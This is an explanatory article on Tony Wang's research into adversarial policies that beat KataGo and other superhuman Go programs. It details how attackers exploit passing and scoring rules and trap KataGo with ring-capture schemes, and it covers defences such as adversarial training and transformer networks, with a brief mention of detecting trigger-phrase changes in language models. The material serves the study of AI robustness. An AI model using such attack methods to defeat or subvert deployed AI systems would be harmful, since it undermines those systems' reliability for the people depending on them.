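# Tony Wang and the adversarial policies that beat superhuman Go AIs

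## Who is Tony Wang, and what did his team set out to test?

Tony Tong Wang is a computer scientist who studies adversarial robustness, which is how well an AI system performs when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. He is joint first author, with Adam Gleave, of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), a paper on Go, the board game in which two players compete to surround territory. The team trained programs to defeat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. These programs play Go badly enough that human amateurs beat them, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human player.

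Tony Wang is working towards a doctorate in the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Nir Shavit advises him, according to the profile page *Tony Wang* at FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit that Gleave founded. He also gave MIT as his affiliation in October 2025 on *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, by Goel, Kim and colleagues, to which he and Avichal Goel contributed equally. The paper presents a way to train a language model to describe in ordinary words how later training has changed it, including changes that only show when a user types a secret trigger phrase.

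Wang worked on robustness before the Go project. In his master's thesis, *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* (2021), he studied inputs that an attacker designs to make a classifier mislabel them. He looked at linear and kernel classifiers, which are much simpler than modern neural networks, and found theoretical evidence that accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack are more likely than not to be misaligned. He concluded that anyone who wants a robust classifier should aim for robustness explicitly. Because the result covered only simple models and simple data, it left open whether a very capable system would be different.

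The Go paper has eleven authors. According to its contribution statement, Wang invented and implemented A-MCTS-S, the search procedure the attacking program uses to anticipate its victim's replies. He also wrote other code and ran and analysed many of the experiments. Michael Dennis inspired the project by constructing a board position that gave KataGo trouble, and Kellin Pelrine was the team's Go expert. Gleave managed the project and suggested training against a series of increasingly strong opponents. He also wrote the core of the paper, so its wording is better evidence of what the team agreed on than of Wang's personal views.

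### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Black goes first. Stones never move once placed. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board.

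A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties while the other stayed open. Much of the skill in Go is judging, many moves ahead, whether a group can make two eyes or capture its attackers first.

A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which computer programs generally use, players then score one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection enclosed only by their stones. White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. Wang's team set komi at 6.5.

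Human players usually stop earlier. They agree on which stones are "dead", meaning their owner could not save them, and remove these before counting. Tromp-Taylor rules don't allow this. Their designers wanted them to be completely unambiguous, as the researcher Eric Jang explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A player can therefore lose the points for the empty intersections in a large enclosed area because of a single enemy stone there, even if any human would call that stone dead. Wang's team made one exception and removed enemy stones from inside groups that an algorithm could prove uncapturable. KataGo had trained on these modified rules at least as often as on any other variant, so the team was not testing it on an unfamiliar game.

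### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu released KataGo as open-source software in 2019. An early version beat two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. The networks that Wang's team attacked had trained for far longer than that early version, the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

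A match in July 2026 gives some idea of the gap between KataGo and people. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but with a two-stone head start. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Frank Lantz interviewed in *Go Lives*, put that advantage at about 18 points. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) that Shin also had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds.

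KataGo is built around a neural network that takes a board position as input. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu described its two main outputs as probabilities for the most plausible next moves and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. Researchers call the parts that produce these outputs the policy network and the value network, although in KataGo they are two branches of one network. KataGo can play from the policy network alone, and Wang's team rated that version as comparable to a top-100 European player.

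Normally KataGo looks ahead before choosing a move, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. The search starts at the current board and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position not yet in it. The network evaluates the new position, and the search adds it to the tree and uses the estimate to update the average value of every position on the path that led there. Then the search starts again from the current board. The number of positions a program examines this way before each move is its number of visits.

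On each walk the search has to decide which move to follow. When it is KataGo's turn in the imagined game, it follows the move with the highest total of

average value + α × policy probability × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

where N is the number of positions in the tree from the current one downwards, n is the number from the candidate move downwards, and α is a constant. The average value favours moves that have looked good so far. The rest of the formula favours moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has hardly explored.

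Suppose that α is 1 and N is 101, so that the square root is 10. Move A has an average value of 0.60, a policy probability of 0.5 and 49 examined positions below it, which gives 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. Move B has an average value of 0.55, a policy probability of 0.2 and 4 examined positions below it, which gives 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95. The search therefore follows B. If B turns out badly, its average falls and its bonus shrinks, and later walks return to A. On the opponent's turns, the search mirrors the rule and favours moves that look bad for KataGo. At the end, KataGo is more likely to pick a move the more positions the search has examined below it.

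Search makes the program stronger than its network alone, which makes self-play training possible. KataGo plays games against itself and searches at every move. Training then adjusts the policy network to predict the moves that the search selected, and the value network to predict who won. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better games for the next round of training. Wu named the program after *kata*, the sequences of movements that martial artists practise without an opponent.

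### Average strength and worst-case strength

Wang and colleagues asked whether improving a program's average-case performance also improves its worst-case performance. Average-case performance is how well the program does in the situations it ordinarily meets, and worst-case performance is how well it does against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. If average-case gains do improve the worst case, developers can expect systems to become more robust as they become more capable. Otherwise, developers need to work on robustness separately.

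Image classifiers that rival people on ordinary pictures still fail on pictures that an attacker has altered. Go AIs seemed more likely to withstand attack, because KataGo learns from games in which its opponent tries to win at every move, while a typical image classifier learns from photographs that nobody designed to fool it.

There is also a mathematical argument that self-play can produce unexploitable strategies. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy is sure of at least the game's minimax value, the best result anyone can guarantee against perfect opposition, so even a specialised opponent cannot exploit it. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to such an equilibrium. One is fictitious play,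 which George Brown described in 1951, where each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play.

Actual self-play falls short of this ideal. KataGo's training does not compute exact best replies, and it covers a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10^172 possible states. Self-play can also fail to converge when strategies are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns only to beat its latest self can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back without becoming harder to beat. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that real-world games such as Go become more transitive as players improve. On that view, cycles might hinder a program early in training but should be rare at KataGo's level.

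Search was another reason for optimism. A network that misjudges a position may correctly judge the positions a few moves later, and the search can use those later evaluations to correct the first one. In 2020 Gleave himself told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that a program with tree search would be much harder to attack, because the attacker would have to fool the network even after the search had reached the consequences of a stupid action. But the protection is limited, because the search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

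KataGo still had to have weaknesses, because no existing computer can play Go optimally. Nobody knew how bad they were, or whether an attacker could find them with reasonable effort.

### Earlier attacks on game-playing programs

The method began with simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues took programs that an OpenAI team had trained by self-play to compete in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts. They trained new opponents whose only goal was to beat one particular program. Such an opponent is called an adversarial policy, or an adversary, and the program it attacks is its victim.

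The victims had trained for at least 500 million time steps, and the adversaries for no more than 20 million. In the penalty shootout, the adversarial goalkeeper fell over and wriggled without trying to block the ball, and the kicker then failed to kick properly and sometimes fell over too. A goalkeeper making random movements looked similarly strange but had no such effect, so strangeness alone did not explain the kicker's failure. When the researchers hid the goalkeeper's position from the kicker, the kicker became largely immune to the adversary, though it then played terribly against normal opponents. This showed that the adversary won through what the victim observed, without physically getting in its way.

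In the same interview with Filan, Gleave said the main limitation was that these robots were far from the best AI could do, and his team had not yet attacked a system like AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten top human players.

Timbers and colleagues came closer with a method called approximate best response, which Wang's team describes as concurrent work. They attacked a private replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and won 90% of games when it played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They wanted to estimate exploitability, or how far the best possible counter-strategy could push the result past the game's minimax value. Any successful adversary sets a lower bound on this, since the best counter-strategy must do at least as well. Wang's team estimated that the replica with 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman.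 That left some doubt about whether the attack would work on a program that was clearly superhuman and searched much more deeply.

### What would count as an exploit

Wang's team picked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It played far above human level, and in Go, average performance should be a good guide to worst-case performance. They reasoned that if an attack worked on KataGo, many other systems would probably be vulnerable too. This inference depends on Go programs being harder to exploit than most systems, and the team acknowledged that Go programs might instead be unusually vulnerable.

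The team also defined what the attacker could do, which security researchers call a threat model. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Lan and colleagues had recently shown that KataGo, with fewer than 50 visits, played poorly after someone added two specially chosen moves to the board. Wang's team considered that setup unrealistic, since an attacker who can dictate the opponent's moves could make the opponent resign.

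The victim was fixed, so it did not learn from its losses, which favours the attacker. Gleave had told Filan he had some sympathy for such victims, because if someone could erase his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a way to make him blunder reliably. But companies also commonly release AI systems with networks that stay the same after training.

Finally, the adversary had gray-box access. It could run the victim's network on any position and see the output, but it could not read the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who can run their own copy of a Go program has at least this much access.

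An adversary could meet these conditions just by being a better Go player. Someone could train KataGo for longer, or let the new program search more deeply, and beat the old version without exposing any particular flaw. The team therefore recorded how much computation the adversary used in training and during play, as well as how often it won.

They also looked for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats easily. General skill at Go cannot explain such a result, so the likely cause is a specific weakness in KataGo. The team used human amateurs for this comparison and found that most amateurs could beat the adversary, even though KataGo beats professionals.

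## How did a weak player learn to beat KataGo, and how often did it win?

The adversary began as a neural network with random weights, so its first moves were close to random. It improved by playing repeatedly against KataGo. Wang and colleagues call this method victim-play, to distinguish it from the self-play that produced KataGo.

The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo. The team trained the adversary only on its own turns, because training it on KataGo's turns too would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

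The team started the adversary from a random network because an attacker with gray-box access cannot read KataGo's weights, and so cannot copy them. They also expected a random start to encourage exploration, whereas a copy might only have become a slightly stronger Go player. But a random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent, and a long run of defeats teaches it little about which moves were better. KataGo's training code, which the team adapted, reduced this problem because it also trains the network to predict other facts about a game, such as which player ends up owning each point. The adversary could therefore learn something from games it lost.

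The team also used a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early one. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved to a stronger network. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, the team gradually gave that network more visits.

### How the adversary searches

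An ordinary Go search assumes that the opponent will look for good replies. This is a poor assumption for an adversary, because it would reject any trap that a competent opponent could escape, including traps that KataGo would fall into. Wang's procedure, A-MCTS-S (short for "Adversarial Monte Carlo Tree Search: Sample"), uses KataGo's own policy network to predict the replies. Each walk through the tree works as follows:

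1. On the adversary's turns, the search follows the move with the highest total of average value and exploration bonus, just as KataGo's search does on its own turns.
2. On KataGo's turns, the search runs KataGo's policy network on the position and draws a move at random according to the probabilities it outputs.
3. The search adds new positions and updates the averages as KataGo's search does, except that positions where KataGo is to move do not count towards the averages or the final choice of move unless the game has ended there.

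Suppose the adversary can make a threat that wins the game if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo defends, and KataGo's policy network gives the defence a probability of 10%. An ordinary search would concentrate on the defence, so the threat's average value would fall towards zero. A-MCTS-S follows the defence in only about one simulation in ten, so the average settles near 0.9 and the adversary makes the threat.

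This prediction works well when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo does search, it sometimes finds a defence that its policy network misses, so A-MCTS-S underestimates KataGo. A recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, avoids this by simulating KataGo's whole search at every position where KataGo is to move. This multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so an adversary with 600 visits facing a KataGo with 4,096 would need up to about 2.5 million simulated visits to choose one move.

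The team therefore used A-MCTS-R mainly to measure how much a better prediction would help. In one set of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary lost nine, and Pelrine found that in five of them it had made a mistake in a winning position. With A-MCTS-R, the adversary found the right move in all five positions. One needed 100,000 simulated visits, but two needed only 10.

### The pass-adversary and the scoring dispute

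The team's first successful attacker, the pass-adversary, won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo's strongest network without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, or roughly 20 days on a single V100.

FAR AI's *Pass attack* describes a strategy in which the adversary claims one corner and scatters weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo surrounds these stones and could easily capture most of them, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, the adversary scores its corner, while KataGo gets no points for the empty space in the large areas that still contain enemy stones.

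In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and it won the three in which it did not pass. After its final move in each game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. Its predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86.

Many Go players did not accept this as a real defeat. On the forum LessWrong, several commenters on *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* objected that human players would have agreed the scattered stones were dead and given KataGo the win. One critic also argued that the team scored the games under different rules from those KataGo had trained under.

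Wang and colleagues answered these objections in an appendix. KataGo has optional settings for more human play, including one that encourages it to pass when the game looks decided. The team had turned these off, so KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and was set to follow. Those rules remove dead stones only from inside groups that nobody could ever capture, and KataGo's groups in the disputed games were not that secure. The critic checked this definition and withdrew the claim, concluding that KataGo was simply playing badly in unfamiliar positions.

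The reply settles the question about the rules, but the weakness was still narrow. A commenter in the same discussion reported that David Wu, KataGo's creator, could reproduce the bad passes with the policy network alone, and that they stopped once he allowed even a tiny amount of search. The team later found that the attack quickly became less effective as search increased. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the pass-adversary won 15.3% of games using A-MCTS-S and 87.8% using A-MCTS-R. At 16 visits even A-MCTS-R won only 8%, and by 32 visits the attack no longer worked. People normally run KataGo with far more search than that.

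The team then blocked the trick by changing KataGo's code. The defended KataGo can pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside territory it would keep even if it never answered another move. The pass-adversary lost all 1,600 games against this version. The defence weakened KataGo only slightly, since the defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when both played without search. It also makes KataGo play on long after a game is decided, which is tedious for a human opponent.

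### How the cyclic-adversary developed

With passing blocked, the team repeated the attack on the defended KataGo, starting from an even earlier network. This produced the cyclic-adversary, which wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones.

Pelrine examined games from different stages of the adversary's training. Early on, the adversary had no consistent plan and beat weak versions of KataGo by capturing groups whose liberties they had misjudged. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building one huge group with few liberties. It could beat the strongest network this way when KataGo played without search, but it won almost no games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

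After about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings of stones. It still struggled when KataGo used search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to produce positions in which KataGo's fatal mistake came several moves before the capture. KataGo then had to search further ahead to detect the danger. The final version trained for 545 million steps.

### A game from the first trap to the capture

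FAR AI's *Game analysis* details one game in which a slightly earlier version of the adversary played White against the defended KataGo, which used 1,600 visits. White's opening moves were so poor that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. Pelrine thought a strong human would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20, White began building a small square group that a player would normally consider dead, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, leaving the centre to KataGo. The team suspects that this made KataGo more likely to ignore later moves in the centre, because it was already strong there.

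At move 74, White started using its "dead" stones to set up an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, KataGo's stones in the top left formed a closed ring, and White surrounded it. KataGo could still have saved the ring just before move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving moves. KataGo played elsewhere, and after White's move 189 the ring could not escape. The game lasted another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

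KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. In some games the estimate swings wildly near the end. In one game, with 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. The adversary captured the ring at move 273. The adversary's own estimates change much more slowly.

The attack sometimes fails. In all ten of the adversary's losses that the team studied, it had built a ring or something very close to one. In four, it missed a chance to capture the ring. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, though often with moves it might have played anyway.

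### How often the cyclic-adversary won

The adversary used 600 visits per move in these tests, and the team estimated that KataGo is superhuman at about 128 visits or more. "Undefended" means the original KataGo, without the restriction on passing.

| KataGo's settings | Games won by the cyclic-adversary |
|---|---|
| Defended, no search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Defended, 4,096 visits | 95.7% |
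| Undefended, 4,096 visits | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Undefended, 1 million visits | 82% of 50 games |
| Undefended, 10 million visits | 72% of 25 games |

The adversary did at least as well against the undefended KataGo, which had no restriction on passing, so its success did not depend on any weakness the restriction might have created.

The win rates at one million and ten million visits are less precise because they come from only 50 and 25 games. Their margins of error are about 11 and 18 percentage points, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be due to chance. Still, an adversary with 600 visits won most of its games against a program that examined more than 16,000 times as many positions per move. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so adding more search is not a practical defence.

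Training the cyclic-adversary took just under 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, or roughly 2,100 days on a single V100. This was about a hundred times as much as training the pass-adversary took.

### Why different versions report different results

The paper changed a great deal between November 2022 and July 2023. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) described an adversary that made KataGo end the game too early. The KataGo it beat used little or no search, so "professional-level" was a reasonable description.

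The second version added the cyclic-adversary and a full account of the scoring rules. The team also retested the pass-adversary with settings closer to those of normal matches. An early cyclic-adversary, trained against victims with at most 256 visits, won 398 of 548 games (72.6%) against the defended KataGo with 2,048 visits.

For the third version, the team extended the curriculum to victims with about 131,000 visits, which produced the stronger adversary in the table. They also added Pelrine's games and the tests on other Go programs. By the time Wang and colleagues presented the work at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2023, the title included the word "Superhuman" and the abstract gave a win rate above 97%. The fourth version also covered the retraining that KataGo's developers had begun in response.

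### Wang beats the adversary

Wang, a novice at Go, played both adversaries. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he beat the cyclic-adversary by 65.5 points as White and by 36.5 as Black. He beat the pass-adversary by more than 250 points with each colour.

These games were flawed because the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict Wang's replies, and Wang does not play like KataGo. The team conjectured that better predictions would not have made much difference, because the adversaries also did poorly against versions of KataGo they had not trained to beat.

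A larger test supports Wang's result. The team put the cyclic-adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where anyone could play it for a month. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked it around 17 kyu, a novice level.

### Pelrine beats KataGo

Pelrine is a strong amateur, ranked 6 dan. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares that rank to an international master in chess, well below the top professionals. He studied the cyclic-adversary's games and then used its method with no help from a computer during play.

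One of his opponents was a recent KataGo network with 100,000 visits. By move 36 he had placed a small group for KataGo to surround. By move 95 he had reached a position where KataGo's best move was to complete the ring around that group, and by move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save the ring.

He played 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest bot available there, and won 14. He also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He then gave the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. With nine extra stones, a top human player would be virtually certain to beat any opponent, human or computer.

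The method still takes skill. A player has to keep the inner group alive long enough, surround the ring without letting it break out, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. According to the essay, most readers could not do this. But Pelrine's wins show that the attack does not depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find.

### Other Go programs

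The team also tested the cyclic-adversary on two other programs without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. The team considered both programs superhuman because they searched deeply enough to win most games against KataGo at 128 visits.

These win rates look low. In a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, writing for the team, used Go ratings to explain why they matter. The world's top-ranked player had a rating of 3,828. In the standard Elo system, a player rated D points below an opponent has an expected win rate of

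1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

For a win rate of 3.5%, 10^(D/400) is about 27.6, so D is about 576. A player who won 3.5% of games against the world number one would therefore be rated about 3,250. Wang gave 3,245, which he said was in the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so a player with the same win rate against it should be rated even higher. Yet the adversary had lost to Wang, who called himself "a weak amateur", so ELF OpenGo must have a specific weakness too.

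The 3.5% win rate is imprecise because it comes from only five wins. But even a true win rate of 1% would imply a rating of about 3,030, higher than the 2,979 that the paper gives for Europe's top professional.

The adversary was also at a disadvantage in these games because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Pelrine, who didn't have this handicap, beat Leela Zero when it used 100,000 visits and won six of nine games when it used 4,096. Wang pointed to a video in which two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, appeared to misjudge rings as well, though the team had not yet confirmed this.

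## Why does KataGo misjudge rings of stones, and can it be repaired?

KataGo estimates a high probability of winning until just before it loses the ring, even when it searches deeply. This suggests that its network misjudges positions with a large ring.

### Wu's liberty-counting hypothesis

David Wu offered an explanation in February 2023 in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo used a convolutional neural network, in which each layer computes values for every point on the board from the previous layer's values at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore moves only one point per layer, which Wu compared to a game of telephone.

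To judge a fight, the network needs to know roughly how many liberties a group has, and a large group's liberties may be far apart. Wu suggested that the network learns to pass running totals along the connected stones. At each stone, it would take the total arriving from one side, add any liberties next to that stone, and pass the result to the other side.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could go wrong. Suppose four stones, A, B, C and D, form a line, and each has one liberty of its own. B receives a total of 1 from A and a total of 2 from C, which has added its own liberty to D's. Adding B's own liberty gives the correct total of 4.

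In a ring of 16 stones around a three-by-three area, where four of the stones have one liberty each, the correct count is again 4. At a stone with no liberty of its own, the totals arriving clockwise and anticlockwise have each gone all the way round after 16 layers. Each total is 4, so adding them gives 8. The totals don't record which liberties they already include, so after another lap the count is 16.

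A ring with four liberties is in serious danger of losing a capturing race against surrounding stones that have six. A network that miscounts the ring's liberties as eight would evaluate it as safe for now and play elsewhere, as KataGo does.

A correct method would have to track which points it had already counted. Wu argued that this is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity, and that ordinary games give little reason to learn it. He estimated that large rings that are not already safe occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the shortcut almost always works. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

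Wu told Go Magic that one of his first improvements let the network gather information from the whole board within a single layer, so KataGo is not limited to passing information between neighbours. His hypothesis is therefore about the method that training favours, and KataGo might in principle learn a better one.

### Evidence for the hypothesis

Wu said he was more than 70% confident that his account was qualitatively right, or at least that convolutional networks and scarce data were the main reason for the fault.

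His most direct evidence came from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. In many positions, when he broke the ring so that its stones no longer formed a closed loop, but kept the inner group enclosed, the misjudgement disappeared. KataGo had the same problem with closed rings whether most of their liberties lay outside the ring or between it and the inner group.

The essay's author doubted Wu's theory because KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supported his theory, since KataGo handled such liberties well until there was a large ring. His test is good evidence that the closed ring triggers the error, but it does not establish that the network counts liberties twice, because any other shortcut that fails on rings would produce the same pattern.

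In an interview with Go Magic, Wu described another such shortcut. An eye is false if the stones around it need that point to stay connected, because the owner may eventually have to fill it. Players often judge this from the four points diagonal to the eye, and if the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false. In a ring, however, the stones can also connect through the rest of the ring, so an eye that looks false may be real. Human players can make this mistake too. But it would make a network underestimate a ring's safety, whereas the attack depends on KataGo overestimating the safety of its own ring. Wu also said that people are not entirely sure why neural networks misjudge rings.

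Wang and colleagues looked for the fault inside the network by comparing its activations, the values it computes at each layer, for two positions. The positions differed by a single stone, so that one had a closed ring and the other a broken ring. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed sharply at layer 26 in a few channels, which are separate sets of values covering the whole board.

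The team then gave the closed ring to a version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions. Its activations in these channels differed from the original network's in much the same way as the original's had changed when the team broke the ring. This suggests that the channels are related to the weakness and that the extra training affected them. The comparison doesn't show what the channels compute, so the error could be an inflated liberty count or something else.

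### Wang's question: the network or the training?

In the same February 2023 discussion, Wang, writing for the team, asked whether the fault lay with convolutional networks or with AlphaZero-style self-play training. Wu's theory suggested that it lay with convolutional networks, but Wang noted that some researchers who study multi-agent systems consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play can leave a program exploitable.

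Comparing the Go programs of the time could not settle the question, because they shared both features. Wu had tried test positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program modelled on AlphaZero, and all three badly misjudged rings. He said he had no idea whether a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, would do better.

### KataGo's first repair

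If large rings are too rare in self-play, an obvious remedy is to add more. In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. They kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in ordinary games. As Go players online found other kinds of ring, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

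According to Wu, KataGo's judgement of many ring positions changed dramatically within two months. He took this as further evidence that such positions had been too rare for the network to learn from. By May 2023, the original cyclic-adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using 32 visits. With 11 visits, KataGo still lost 119 of 2,050 games, or 5.8%.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, for the equivalent of about 1,155 days on a single V100. It won 47% of 400 games against the same KataGo network, now using 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

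The repair had therefore made KataGo better at resisting one version of the attack, but not at judging rings in general. The adversary did need more computation for each gain in win rate than it had against the original KataGo. Wang and colleagues thought that much more of this training might eventually make the computation needed to exploit KataGo impractical.

### Three stronger defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested whether more thorough repairs would work. Tom Tseng wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments, and Wang, Pelrine and Gleave jointly advised the project.

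They judged a defence by three standards:

- KataGo should not make losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid.
- Training a successful attacker should require a large amount of computation.
- Giving KataGo more search should efficiently overcome any weakness that remained.

The table gives their main results. Most of the figures appear in the longer version that Tseng, McLean and colleagues posted in 2024 as *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computation used to train the victim. All the attackers used 600 visits.

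| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
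| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

#### Hand-made positions

The first defence was to train KataGo on ring positions, which its developers were already doing. By December 2023, KataGo had received a year of this training, over twice as much as the network that Wang and colleagues had beaten. Tseng and colleagues trained two new attackers against it.

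One adversary continued to target rings. The other started from an early version of the cyclic-adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings, and found a different weakness, called the "gift attack". KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids the move because it would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary arranges the fight so that one of its dead groups comes back to life when KataGo can't recapture.

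KataGo trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. This attack works less well when KataGo searches more deeply, but it shows that misjudging rings was not KataGo's only serious weakness.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which beat the May 2024 network by surrounding larger, oblong rings. It won more than half its games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The team considered the December 2023 network superhuman at roughly a thousandth of that number.

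#### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, the team trained KataGo and the attacker in turns, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic-adversary. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games with 256 visits. It also kept its defences against earlier adversaries, because its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. This avoided the endless cycle that a commenter had imagined in the 2023 discussion, in which a network learns to defend against rings in one corner, then forgets this when the attacker moves to another.

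The defence failed because KataGo did not generalise to the next variation. The adversaries changed the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. People could hardly see any difference in how to defend the new positions, but KataGo lost again each time the attacker found a new version.

The team also trained a new attacker that had never played the networks from the intermediate rounds. It learned to make KataGo build a ring containing bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These are normally strong connections, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. At the end of the attack, the attacker threatens to split a joint. KataGo defends the joint, when it could have saved the ring by capturing one of several vulnerable enemy stones. The attacker then captures the whole ring.

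This attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096. Repeated training had therefore given KataGo some protection, especially with more search. It had also left KataGo weaker than the original 2022 version, which won 66% of games against the defended version when both used 4,096 visits.

#### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

The third defence addressed Wang's question directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program by self-play, much as Wu had trained KataGo, but replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which is designed for grids such as images. A transformer can compare distant points within a single layer, so it does not have to pass liberty counts from neighbour to neighbour.

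The program trained for the equivalent of 563 days on a V100 GPU, far less than KataGo. With 32,768 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at that setting.

The original cyclic-adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against a transformer-based Go program using 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% against the program using 65,536 visits. In total, the adversary's training used 4.67 times as much compute as the transformer's, but most of that had gone into the original attack on KataGo. The further training took about 409 V100 days, less than the transformer's training. Pelrine also reproduced the attack by hand.

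This result shows that convolutional networks are not the only ones that misjudge rings. It weakens the part of Wu's hypothesis that depends on passing information between neighbours, since a transformer, which does not have that limitation, made a similar mistake. It does not weaken his point about scarce data, because a transformer learning from self-play would also see few large rings. The two kinds of network may have learned different shortcuts that fail in the same rare positions.

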